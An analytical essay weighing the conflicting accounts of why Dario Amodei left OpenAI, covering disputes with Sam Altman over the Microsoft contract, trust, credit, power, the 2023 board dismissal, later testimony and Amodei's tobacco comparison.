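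| | The New Yorker, quoted by Mowshowitz | 龙 | 量子位 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Amodei asked for | The clause preserved, as the first item on a ranked list of safety demands | No Microsoft veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI | A written term that Microsoft could not stop OpenAI from joining a laboratory closer to AGI |
| What Altman told him | That he agreed | That Microsoft would not accept it | That he would deal with it |
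| What Amodei says went wrong | In June, as the deal was closing, he found a new term letting Microsoft block mergers, and Altman denied it was there | Altman had given way, or had never raised the matter, and then lied about it | The term never got into the contract, and Altman let him think the two sides had discussed it |

The last two columns both summarise Roose's article, so there are only two accounts here. They are compatible if Microsoft refused to sign a sentence protecting OpenAI's freedom to merge and Altman truthfully reported this. Amodei could have heard about the refusal in the spring and still been shocked by the veto in June, because a contract that didn't mention mergers might still have left OpenAI free to merge, while one with a veto did not.

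Amodei told The New Yorker that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". That figure is too high, because OpenAI could also help a rival without merging, by sharing research or no longer training competing models. But Amodei had lost the item he cared about most. If Altman agreed to it in good faith and gave it up when the deal required, he changed his mind, and he should have told Amodei before the contract was ready to sign.

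Altman's reported denial is more serious. According to the magazine, Amodei read the provision aloud, pointing to the text, and finally made another colleague confirm to Altman that it existed. An executive may not know of a term that lawyers added late, which would explain a first denial. It is much harder to explain why he would keep denying it after hearing it read aloud, unless the two men were really arguing about what it meant. If the scene happened as Amodei tells it, this episode looks the most like a lie.

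Altman told the magazine he doesn't remember it, and 量子位 reports that he gave Roose the same answer. He could have forgotten a quarrel after seven years, but his answer doesn't offer an alternative to Amodei's account. The 2019 contract would show whether it included the veto, but not what Altman said about the veto.

OpenAI has never stood aside for anyone under the clause. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid rise towards superintelligence. The New Yorker wrote that this was arguably the moment when, under the charter, OpenAI might stop competing and start working with others.

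### Two lists and a rapper

In 2020 OpenAI was preparing to offer GPT-3 to outside customers through an API, an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman which customers had been let into the initial private test. According to 龙, Altman sent him a list of approved customers, and Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. 量子位 adds that Amodei suspected management of bypassing the internal review to speed up sales.

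If Altman knew the list was incomplete and presented it as complete, this was a lie. If he knew of the longer list and didn't mention it, this was misleading by omission. It was neither if the longer list was newer, as one would expect in a test that kept growing, or if somebody else had drawn it up. The dates on the two lists and the name of whoever approved the extra customers would help considerably in deciding between these explanations, but neither digest gives those details or reports a reply from Altman on this point. On what is public, the lists show that Amodei had become suspicious but provide little evidence of whether his suspicion was justified.

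The Kanye West episode doesn't fit under any of the four headings. Altman met the rapper in 2020 and proposed letting him into the GPT-3 test. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award, and Clark, who ran policy, thought it too risky to give him an unreleased model. OpenAI never made the offer because Clark's objection prevailed, which is how a safety check should work. Altman broke no promise and hid nothing, though IBTimes UK made the story sound like part of a scandal by putting it in a headline next to the supposed deals with China and Russia. Amodei still counted the proposal against Altman as a sign of poor judgment about who should have the technology, and it is fair evidence of that.

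### The conference room

A few months after his November 2019 email about Amodei's promotion, Altman called Dario and Daniela into a conference room. According to Hagey, he accused them of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another top executive, so Daniela fetched her, and she said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began to shout.

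The New Yorker tells much the same story, based on Amodei's notes and a person briefed on the exchange. In the notes, Altman says he has it on "good authority" that the Amodeis are plotting a coup. When he denies saying this, Daniela answers, "You just said that." Altman told the magazine that this wasn't quite his recollection and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

Altman's reply softens the accusation but doesn't address what made them shout, which was whether he had named a source and then denied it. If he did, the denial was false, and he can hardly have believed it a minute after naming her. A kinder explanation is that the executive may have told him something in confidence, then disowned it when she faced the people she had complained about, and Altman might have retreated to protect her. He would still have lied, though many managers would forgive him for it.

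The harder question is whether Altman was right about the plot. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the group around Amodei had asked the board to remove Altman before leaving. Set beside the siblings' denial, this looks bad for them. The two can both be true in any of these ways:

- **Timing.** The confrontation took place in early 2020 and the group left at the end of the year. They may have gone to the board in between, perhaps because of the way Altman had treated them.
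- **The act.** Altman accused them, in Hagey's version, of getting colleagues to complain. Someone who complains to the board himself can truthfully deny that, though the denial would mislead.
- **The people.** Other members of the group may have gone to the board without the siblings.

If none of these explanations holds, the Amodeis lied to Altman, as they accuse him of doing to them, because they had already asked the board to remove him when they told him they weren't plotting against him. Timing seems the most likely explanation, since relations grew steadily worse during 2020, but that is a guess until someone establishes when the Amodeis approached the board.

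It was also unusually hard in this family to tell complaining about Altman from plotting against him. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board, so anyone who complained to him about Altman over dinner was talking to one of the people who supervised him.

People also dispute the board minutes. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, Karnofsky objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time cited by The New Yorker, he voted against it, but the minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and it gave the magazine the minutes.

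### Notes, memos and the dismissal

龙 writes that Amodei began keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him. Tech Brew quoted this sentence from the notes that The New Yorker obtained: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

Notes made at the time are more reliable than six-year-old memories, but a log of the times someone misled you omits the times he kept his word. Ten broken promises out of twelve would make Altman impossible to work with, while ten out of several hundred would make him a fairly ordinary executive. The New Yorker says there is no smoking gun in the notes or in Sutskever's memos to the board. It describes an accumulation of smaller incidents, such as telling contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. In another, Altman offered two people the same job, which is a clear case of making conflicting promises.

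Sutskever's memos matter because he and Amodei were never close and were on opposite sides in 2018. In 2023 he gathered about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material to persuade his fellow directors that Altman and Brockman shouldn't be running OpenAI. One memo opens with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of", and the first item is "Lying". The board dismissed Altman that November, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

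The board gave few details when it dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, gave more on a podcast six months later. According to Fortune (2024), she said that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without warning the board, and that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, an investment vehicle he gave up control of in April 2024.

A third charge comes from Hagey's biography, as summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. It is that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Like the GPT-3 lists, this charge concerns what had passed a review, but it goes further because Altman is said to have made a definite false statement to the board, whose job was to supervise him. He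 may have been misinformed, but if he wasn't, he lied to the board about safety.

The board also learned by accident that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India, as a test, without completing a required safety review. An employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it.

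Days after the dismissal, Reuters reported that the board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that he had declined. Amodei had himself lost confidence in Altman three years earlier. Sutskever, questioned under oath in 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, said he didn't know which side had called first, and that he had opposed the merger, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Amodei's refusal counts a little against the theory that he had wanted Altman's job all along, though by then he had his own company to lose.

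### The review

Altman returned within days under a settlement that included an outside investigation. Two new directors, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, oversaw it, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

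This is OpenAI's main answer to everything the old board alleged. When Toner spoke out that May, Taylor pointed to the review and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter.

The investigation would be a better answer if OpenAI had published a report, but it released only a summary, and the lawyers briefed directors orally. Altman told The New Yorker that he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received those briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that the doubts might make another investigation necessary. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, calls the first one mostly fake and thinks it looked only for crimes. That may be unfair to the lawyers. But the summary's main finding is that Altman's directors had stopped trusting him, and it doesn't clear him of what Amodei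 accuses him of, because a man can be untrustworthy without breaking the law or giving a board grounds to dismiss him.

### Under oath

Musk's suit, filed in 2024, accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Musk's lawyers used evidence from former insiders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

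Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified by recording that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Amodei says something very similar happened to him in 2018. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause for the dismissal. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo about lying. He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return because, CBS News also reports him saying, he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, but he didn't say he had been wrong about Altman.

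So four people who worked closely with Altman or supervised him reached similar conclusions, but they are not four independent witnesses. Sutskever said in his deposition that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. Amodei, Sutskever and Murati now run companies that compete with OpenAI, and Toner lost her board seat in the affair. The other three described how Altman had treated them, which makes Amodei's general account of him more believable but can't confirm what Altman told Amodei about a contract in 2019.

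On the stand, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations, criticised the board's handling of his removal and attributed part of the trouble to "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. He also testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself and, after his death, for his children. Mowshowitz distrusts Altman but finds his account of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

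People on a call after Altman's dismissal said that when the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, he told them, "I can't change my personality." Altman told The New Yorker he doesn't recall saying this. When the magazine asked whether running an AI company calls for special integrity, he first said that many businesses could have a huge impact on society. He later sent a statement saying that it does and that he feels the responsibility every day.

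### A fifth of the computing power

In 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged computing power to its superalignment team for research on controlling superhuman AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and a researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

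That figure and the promised fifth are shares of different totals, since the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. If OpenAI's computing power had grown fivefold since the pledge, 2% of the new total would equal 10% of the old one, half of what it promised. OpenAI had also given itself four years to deliver, but it dissolved the team after about one.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, says that when he complained to Murati, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. If Altman knew that when OpenAI announced it, the pledge was a lie, not a promise dropped because priorities changed. Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool", meaning that people had stayed in their jobs because of it, as Amodei had stayed because of a promise in 2018. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied to the article that the company's current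 alignment team is one of its largest research programmes and has plenty of computing power. That may well be true, and it would be a good reason to trust OpenAI's current work more than its announcements.

### Trust and vision

In June 2026, Emily Chang asked Amodei on Bloomberg's programme "The Circuit" what really happened (transcript in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He said there were valid disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him as well. He said it is very hard to stay when you feel that someone isn't honest and isn't in it for the reasons they give, and that there was no point in arguing "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". He didn't name Altman in this answer or give an example.

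Business Today (2026) said he left over concerns about AI safety and governance, which is close to the explanation he had just called insufficient.

Amodei was not especially forthcoming himself. When Chang asked why he and Altman hadn't held hands in New Delhi, he blamed the summit's poor organisation. She pointed out that everyone else had managed it, and he said, "I don't know what to tell you." The confusion may have been real, but he left out the fact that the two men can't stand each other, which was at least an omission, though a trivial one.

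Whether distrust of a leader is a separate reason from safety depends partly on the episode. If OpenAI had made accounting software, Amodei would have been just as angry about the promises of 2018 and the scene in the conference room, because those were about power and being treated honestly. But he would have had no reason to care about the merge-and-assist clause, which exists only because AGI might be dangerous, and the customer lists would have been an ordinary sales matter.

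But OpenAI was making something its own charter treats as dangerous, and in that work nothing can substitute for trust. Suppose a safety measure would prevent 100 units of harm, and Altman would stick to it nine times in ten once it became expensive. His promise is then worth 90. If he would stick to it only three times in ten, his promise is worth 30, and making the measure twice as good would raise that only to 60. Colleagues who disagree about safety can bargain over the measures, but bargaining can't resolve distrust, because any agreement is another promise. This is the best case for Amodei's claim that disagreement was tolerable and dishonesty wasn't, and it makes distrust a form of the safety concern.

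Sutskever reasoned in the same way, writing that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". WilmerHale's summary separates trust from product safety, which makes sense if safety means whether a particular model is fit for release. The separation makes less sense for a company whose directors were supposed to be able to stop it, since they could do that only if its chief executive told them what was going on.

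One objection to Amodei's departure is that if the head of a dangerous project can't be trusted, he has more freedom once the people most willing to challenge him leave. In the interview, Amodei answers that the trustworthy companies should work together to put the untrustworthy ones "in a position where they have to adopt the same standards". He names Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory and whom he has known for 15 years, as a competitor he trusts. The plan doesn't require anyone to trust Altman, because OpenAI would follow the other companies to avoid looking bad.

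The plan does require people to take Amodei's word. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally, it changed its mind and published the change, which is the mildest of the four kinds of conduct. But an employee who joined because of that commitment would have much the same complaint that Amodei had about the Microsoft contract.

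## Power, credit and the terms of the departure

Distrust explains why Amodei wanted to get away from Altman, but not why he fought to keep Brockman off a research project or why some slides for Barack Obama made him angry. Those quarrels were about power and credit, which Hagey adds to safety as motives. The two are different, though both can look like ego. Wanting power means wanting to make decisions, such as who works on what, who reports to whom and which models customers get. Wanting credit means wanting other people to know who did the work. Power can serve safety directly, as when an engineer closes a bridge he thinks is unsafe. Credit helps only indirectly, by giving a researcher more influence with recruits and directors.

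### The staff cuts

In 2017, OpenAI was struggling with Universe, a project to train AI agents to play games and use computers as people do. Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and the important contribution each had made. According to the Journal report, as republished by To Vima, OpenAI then dismissed people one by one. That would be six to twelve people if the report's percentages are correct. Amodei thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel. One of those dismissed later co-founded Anthropic.

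The cuts matter because they damaged Brockman and Sutskever's standing. The episode did not concern safety, and objecting to cruelty is not a bid for power. But by early 2018 Amodei and Altman could agree that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever, and Amodei could make his staying conditional on neither being in charge. This was somewhat unfair to them, since the man who asked for the spreadsheet was also funding the laboratory, but they had drawn it up and the remaining staff knew it.

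### The language project

The clearest fight over control was about GPT. Hagey doesn't date it, but Daniela Amodei had already joined and her brother Dario was still research director, which puts it in 2018 or 2019. Once Radford's work had shown the promise of language models, Brockman wanted to join the work on them, but Dario Amodei wanted to keep him out entirely. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei on his behalf.

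Daniela, who led the project jointly with Radford, told Brockman he couldn't join. When Altman asked whether there was any way to make it work, she offered to step down rather than let Brockman in. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another way. At a later staff meeting, Dario went through the reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford felt that the executives were using his preferences as a weapon in a fight he hadn't asked to join. Brockman and Altman reluctantly gave in.

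Daniela's offer made Altman choose between her and Brockman, which was a strong move if she expected him to choose her. But she would have lost the best job in the laboratory if he had accepted, so the offer doesn't look much like a simple grab for power. She evidently thought Brockman would do real damage.

Hagey doesn't report what sort of damage. The nearest thing to a safety reason comes from Roose. As 龙 relates it, Amodei regarded Brockman as hungry for power and heedless of consequences. Recklessness is a fair reason to keep someone away from a powerful technology, but people also tend to accuse their rivals of it. The one reason Hagey reports, Radford's preference, is an ordinary management reason. A research director is entitled to act on it, though he could have done so without announcing it to the staff.

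By now the Amodeis had a recognisable faction. Colleagues called it "the pandas", after the panda outfit Dario had worn to his sister's costume-party wedding.

### The peer reviews

In March 2020, when relations among the executives were very bad, Altman asked them to review one another in writing. Brockman wrote a long review of Daniela Amodei, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. She rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review from her file.

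Altman had read Brockman's draft beforehand and approved of it. This was poor mediation, because he had called for the reviews to calm a conflict between two camps and then endorsed one camp's complaint before the other had seen it.

The accusation is hard to judge because the same procedure can be both a safety measure and a bureaucratic obstacle. A rule requiring approval for each new GPT-3 customer, for example, would slow sales whatever its motive. According to 量子位, Daniela clashed repeatedly with Brockman and Murati over safety, so some of the processes Brockman disliked may have been safeguards. Without a list of those processes, the review and her reply are evidence only that he saw her as a political operator and that she rejected the description.

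### Slides, a podcast and an email

Amodei told people that Altman downplayed his role at OpenAI. Amodei was also annoyed that Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast, since he had contributed more to it than Brockman. The complaint was partly vanity, but whoever explains a charter in public also shapes what people think it promises, and Amodei later accused Altman of betraying this one.

The Obama episode, also from 2018, is pettier. Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. Amodei asked whom the slides were for, and learned that Brockman and Altman were going to see the former president without him. Hagey tells the story as a slight, and it probably was one, since most people would be irritated to be asked to check the slides but not to come along. Amodei could also have objected on principle, because he cared about what laboratories told people in government,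 but Obama had left office the year before.

In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice president of research, and Altman agreed. Altman described the terms in his November email to the board. Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same treatment in publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had promised "not to denigrate" other people's projects when he had no faith in them.

The first term concerns control. The second concerns credit, and such terms are rarely put to a board in writing. The third reflects complaints from Altman's side. That promise was awkward for Amodei, because a research chief who thinks a project is dangerous has to criticise it, and his critics will decide whether the criticism counts as denigration. The wording is Altman's, and Amodei may have understood the agreement differently.

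The date also fits poorly with Amodei's account of the split. By November 2019 the row over the Microsoft contract was about five months old. If Altman had lied to Amodei's face about a clause meant to protect humanity, it is odd that Amodei then took a promotion that put him directly under Altman. Perhaps he thought he could protect the charter better from a higher post, or perhaps he wanted the post. Either way, what he believed about the contract in June was not yet enough to make him leave.

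### A channel called BATNA

He was already thinking about leaving, though. 量子位 reports that in 2019 he wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override it later. He considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who led OpenAI's research on how models improve with scale, suggested that he take everyone who cared about safety and start a company instead.

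During 2020 Amodei gathered a group of seven, including himself. They set up a secret Slack channel named "BATNA", a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They used it to discuss which researchers to bring, where to raise money, how many GPUs (specialised chips) they would need and what to call the company.

The name describes how the channel affected the talks. In a negotiation, your best alternative is what you get if you walk away, so a worse deal isn't worth accepting. Suppose staying on Altman's existing terms was worth 40 to Amodei and leaving with no plan was worth 45. Concessions worth a little more than 5 would then have kept him. Once he had co-founders and a plan, leaving might be worth 70, and Altman would have had to offer more than 30. So Amodei's demands in late 2020 reflect both his objections to OpenAI and how good his alternative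 had become. Planning to leave isn't the same as plotting to remove the boss, and few people resign from a senior job without some preparation. Altman would still have felt vindicated by the channel, because he had accused Amodei of plotting months earlier.

There are two accounts of the conditions Amodei set for staying. In Hagey's, when Altman came to his house to talk him out of leaving, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman any longer. In Roose's, as both Chinese digests give it, Amodei demanded a safety team with the power to block new product releases. 量子位 calls this the most important condition and writes that Amodei would lead the team. 龙 adds that Amodei expected a refusal and hoped the demand would push Altman into a compromise.

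The versions don't contradict each other, since 龙 describes the veto as one of a series of conditions, but they differ in emphasis. The emphasis matters because it affects whether Amodei seems to have left over safety, or at least over releases, because he couldn't have a veto, or over people, because he had to report to Altman and sit in meetings with Brockman.

### The divorce

OpenAI refused, and the group hired lawyers to negotiate what the participants called "the Divorce". The terms, according to the two digests of Roose's article, covered these points:

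- **Hiring.** The group had a few weeks in which to recruit the OpenAI employees it wanted. After that it could not poach any for a year.
- **Documents.** It could take some internal research papers with it.
- **Speech.** Both sides signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which the parties promise not to speak ill of each other.

These terms were generous for people who were leaving to build the same technology. The hiring window mattered most, because in 2020 very few people had trained a model as large as GPT-3, and many of them worked for Amodei. OpenAI got a year's protection and a quiet departure.

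The agreement on speech has made the feud harder to report. As 龙 describes it, the promise covers what the parties say in public, so an internal message would fall outside it until it leaked. That may be why, during the attempt to remove Altman in 2023, an Anthropic communications executive asked Amodei to delete a Slack message calling Altman and OpenAI "evil". The agreement may also be why Amodei spoke so generally about untrustworthy leaders in his Bloomberg interview. It also gives both camps a reason to talk to journalists anonymously, which is how most of the evidence on the split has come out.

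It is unclear whether the non-disparagement agreement between OpenAI and Amodei's group still binds anyone. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from such agreements unless they were mutual, and this one was. Amodei's complaint to The New Yorker about the betrayed charter is hard to reconcile with the agreement if it is still in force. Anthropic has used non-disparagement agreements too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in an online discussion that the company had never tied them to vested equity (shares an employee has already earned), that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would continue to honour its mutual agreements. OpenAI's standard exit papers, which it has since dropped, were considerably worse because they put vested equity at risk for people who refused to sign.

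### The last meeting

In December 2020 Altman opened an all-staff video meeting with the usual report on research, then handed over to Amodei, who calmly announced that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an organisation focused on safe AI. Staff filled the chat with shocked emoji and wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager was. After Clark typed "I love you all", OpenAI removed the seven from the meeting, cut off their email and Slack, and locked their laptops remotely.

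A few hours later they held their first meeting as a company, with no GPUs and no data, and drank a toast. They had meant to call it Sparrow Systems, but somebody else owned the web domain. The name came from the fable that opens the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which sparrows go looking for an owl to serve them before working out how to tame it. The name is slight evidence that safety was a motive, because they chose it among themselves, before they had customers or investors to impress.

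OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December in a statement that thanked him for "tremendous contributions" and credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020). It described him as co-leader, with Sutskever, in setting the direction of its research, which gave him equal billing with a co-founder. Neither Altman nor Amodei mentioned a disagreement in the statement. Altman looked forward to years of collaboration, and Amodei was quoted as telling the staff meeting, "I want to thank Sam and thank everyone."

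The warmth of OpenAI's notice shows little about what either side felt, because they had just negotiated a promise not to disparage each other. The notice said the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", which fits the public-good company in Amodei's memo. It also put Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, with making AI safer as "a key part" of her new role. Amodei had asked for a safety team that could stop a product, but OpenAI gave safety to the executive who also ran the products. Someone who does both jobs can build safeguards in from the start, while a separate team often hears about problems late, but she has to overrule herself when the two jobs conflict.

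The accounts also differ on how many people left. OpenAI wrote of Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues. Roose puts seven people on the call. Hagey writes that the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen other employees had left within weeks. These figures are consistent if seven people announced their departure in December and the rest used the hiring window. At least a few do seem to have left in January and February. OpenAI's "handful" was about right on the day of the meeting but was too low soon after the new year.

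### What he would have stayed for

Amodei asked for several things and OpenAI granted none, so his departure doesn't show which refusal mattered. His decision might have revealed more if OpenAI had granted one condition and refused the others.

| Granted alone | If he had stayed | If he had left anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to the board | He mainly wanted to be free of Altman, whether from distrust or for the rank | A hearing was no use to him without power over releases, or with Brockman still there |
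| No work with Brockman | The quarrel was largely personal | Brockman was a grievance and not the cause |
| A safety veto over releases | Safety or control mattered more to him than distrust | He didn't believe Altman would respect the veto, or couldn't bear the people |

Something close to two of these experiments had already happened. Amodei had kept Brockman off the language project, the work he cared about most, and he still wanted to leave. In November 2019 Altman promised him equal publicity, and none of the conditions reported a year later involved recognition. Perhaps Altman didn't keep the promise, or Amodei was too proud to ask again. Still, the natural conclusion is that he left for other reasons, though he was angry about credit.

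The reporting line is better evidence of how much Amodei trusted Altman. In 2019 he accepted a job directly under Altman, but a year later he was willing to report only to the board. The shouting match in the conference room and the customer lists for GPT-3 came in between, and he demanded more independence as he lost trust in Altman. He was also demanding rank, since an executive who reports to the board is the chief executive's equal, and one of the directors was Amodei's brother-in-law.

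The veto comes closest to isolating safety as a motive, because neither hurt pride nor dislike of Brockman would have required one. Yet if Amodei's own team held it, it would also have given him a great deal of power over a company that had just begun to depend on releasing products. Granting it would therefore have satisfied him whether he was worried about dangerous models or wanted to run half of OpenAI.

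The veto alone would also have been worth little to someone who distrusted Altman, because Altman could have agreed to it and then bypassed it. A direct line to the board would have let Amodei appeal. Together, the two conditions make sense for someone who fears an accident and doubts his boss's word, which is the best reason to think that safety and distrust lay behind the demand for control. Amodei's interest in DeepMind supports the same conclusion, since he would have worked for Hassabis there, an odd plan for someone who mainly wants to be in charge.

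Amodei's eventual choice doesn't show which motive mattered most to him, because running his own company gave him authority, recognition, colleagues he trusted and the safety mission all at once. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), an interview transcript, co-founder Ben Mann is asked why the founders left and mentions only safety: "We felt like safety wasn't the top priority there." Mann probably believes this, and it may fully explain his own departure, but it leaves out most of what Hagey found about Amodei.

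The Decoder, on the other hand, reads her article as giving plenty of evidence for the safety explanation. That reading is generous, since only three of the episodes she describes are mainly about the dangers of AI: the 2016 debate, the Countries plan and the 2020 memo. Roose's reporting, the veto and the 2019 email about commercial pressure provide stronger evidence for the safety explanation.

### "Because of safety"

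People at OpenAI have their own explanation, that the Amodeis wanted power and used safety to get it. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei often declared that the company must do something because it was morally right. According to 龙, the colleague called this a shortcut to winning any argument and said it infuriated people outside the safety teams. Amodei's circle talked in private Slack channels, in a jargon others couldn't follow. 量子位 writes that anyone who disagreed with Amodei could look indifferent to safety, and that management came to suspect him of using the word "safety" to take over decisions.

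In private, OpenAI employees still describe the siblings as power-hungry people who make a show of their virtue, and accuse them of warning about AI while speeding up its development. Early in 2026 Altman complained that Amodei had spent years trying to undermine him, according to AInauten's *Scoop*, which summarises an Axios report on Altman's internal messages. He had made a similar complaint in the conference room six years earlier.

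The charge has merit even if Amodei was sincere. In 2020 the harms he feared from GPT-3 were mostly predictions that nobody could check against a record. If one faction decides what counts as dangerous, and danger overrides every other consideration, that faction wins every argument it enters, whether or not it is sincere.

Amodei's reply starts from his belief that management would overturn any safeguard that got in the way of business. If he was right, a safety team that could only make recommendations had no real power. Someone who had talked to him at the time told Roose that every day brought a new crisis, and that unless Amodei threw a fit, Altman would do something crazy within 24 hours. Even allowing for exaggeration, this describes a company that relied on one man's anger to restrain Altman. A formal veto would have been better for everyone, including the people who had to deal with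 Amodei's outbursts.

OpenAI's later history gives the reply some support. By 2023 its executives were arguing over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4, had to be reviewed by the safety committee OpenAI ran with Microsoft. In a memo to the directors, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about this. But in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said under oath that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had heard the story from Murati and believed it. Whether Altman deceived anyone about the review remains unproven.

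The reply that safety requires authority over releases is a good argument for the veto, but not for keeping a co-founder off a research team or for a place at the meeting with Obama. The counter-charge is therefore weakest on the veto. It is strongest on the language project, where the Amodeis used their power most openly, because the published accounts describe no specific danger that Brockman's presence would have created.

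Karen Hao criticizes both camps in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*. She writes that the people who feared AGI and those who wanted it faster both claimed "a moral authority to keep AI development within the control of its adherents". She notes that much of what made OpenAI a commercial success, including the research on scaling, had begun as safety projects. Many of those who feared AGI felt the company had taken their work and used it against its original purpose, so their grievance over credit was also one over control.

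VandeHei, summarising Roose, describes Amodei as believing that he is building the bomb and must get there before the reckless do, and he isn't sure whether the reckless means China or Altman. Anyone who believes that will want power for the sake of safety, and will want more of it the more frightened he gets, which is another reason the two motives can't be separated. Sutskever testified that whoever ends up running AGI would most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that a saint would find it very hard to reach that position.

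Giving a veto to someone else, such as a panel of outside experts with no part in the feud, would have helped distinguish a concern for safety from a desire for control. Amodei's colleagues could hardly have accused him of using safety to take over if he had accepted that arrangement and stayed, while insisting on holding the veto himself would have confirmed their suspicion. None of the published accounts reports that either side suggested it.

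## The comparison with tobacco companies

In 2020 the harms Amodei feared from OpenAI's models were still predictions. By the time he was comparing OpenAI to a tobacco company, hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week and bereaved parents were suing OpenAI, so outsiders can check much of the accusation. But he has made at least three versions of it, which differ in whom they accuse and of what.

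### Three versions

In the text that To Vima republished, Hagey writes that Amodei likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies "knowingly hawking a harmful product". He did this "in communication with colleagues in recent months", so the comparison was internal to Anthropic until her reporting made it public. Her paraphrase leaves out concealment, which made the tobacco industry infamous. Many respectable businesses, such as brewers and carmakers, also knowingly sell harmful products.

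Amodei had already made a milder version of the comparison in public. On CBS's "60 Minutes" in November 2025, he told Anderson Cooper that AI companies had to be open about the dangers of their products, or they could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, where "they knew there were dangers, and they didn't talk about them". He was warning the whole industry, including Anthropic.

By September 2026, Amodei was accusing the AI industry of lying. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes his "Sunday Morning" interview: "For too long the industry lied." Mannelli's *IA, Amodei accusa l'industria* (2026) reports that he added that Anthropic had never lied about the risks but much of the sector had. He named no company in that passage and didn't mention tobacco.

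| | "60 Minutes", November 2025 | To colleagues, before March 2026 | "Sunday Morning", September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom he meant | AI companies in general | OpenAI and other rivals | Much of the industry, but not Anthropic |
| What he accused them of | Nothing yet; they might keep quiet about known dangers | Knowingly selling a harmful product | Lying about the risks |
| Compared with tobacco | Yes, and with opioids | Yes | No |
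| Exact words known | Yes | No | Yes |

The private version of the comparison requires the least proof, because it could apply even to a company that openly warns people about its product's dangers. The version in the September 2026 interview requires the most, because it includes an accusation of lying.

### What the cigarette makers knew

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a 1950 article in a leading American medical journal confirmed the link, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Tobacco companies read this research. In February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed it for the company and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the connection between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

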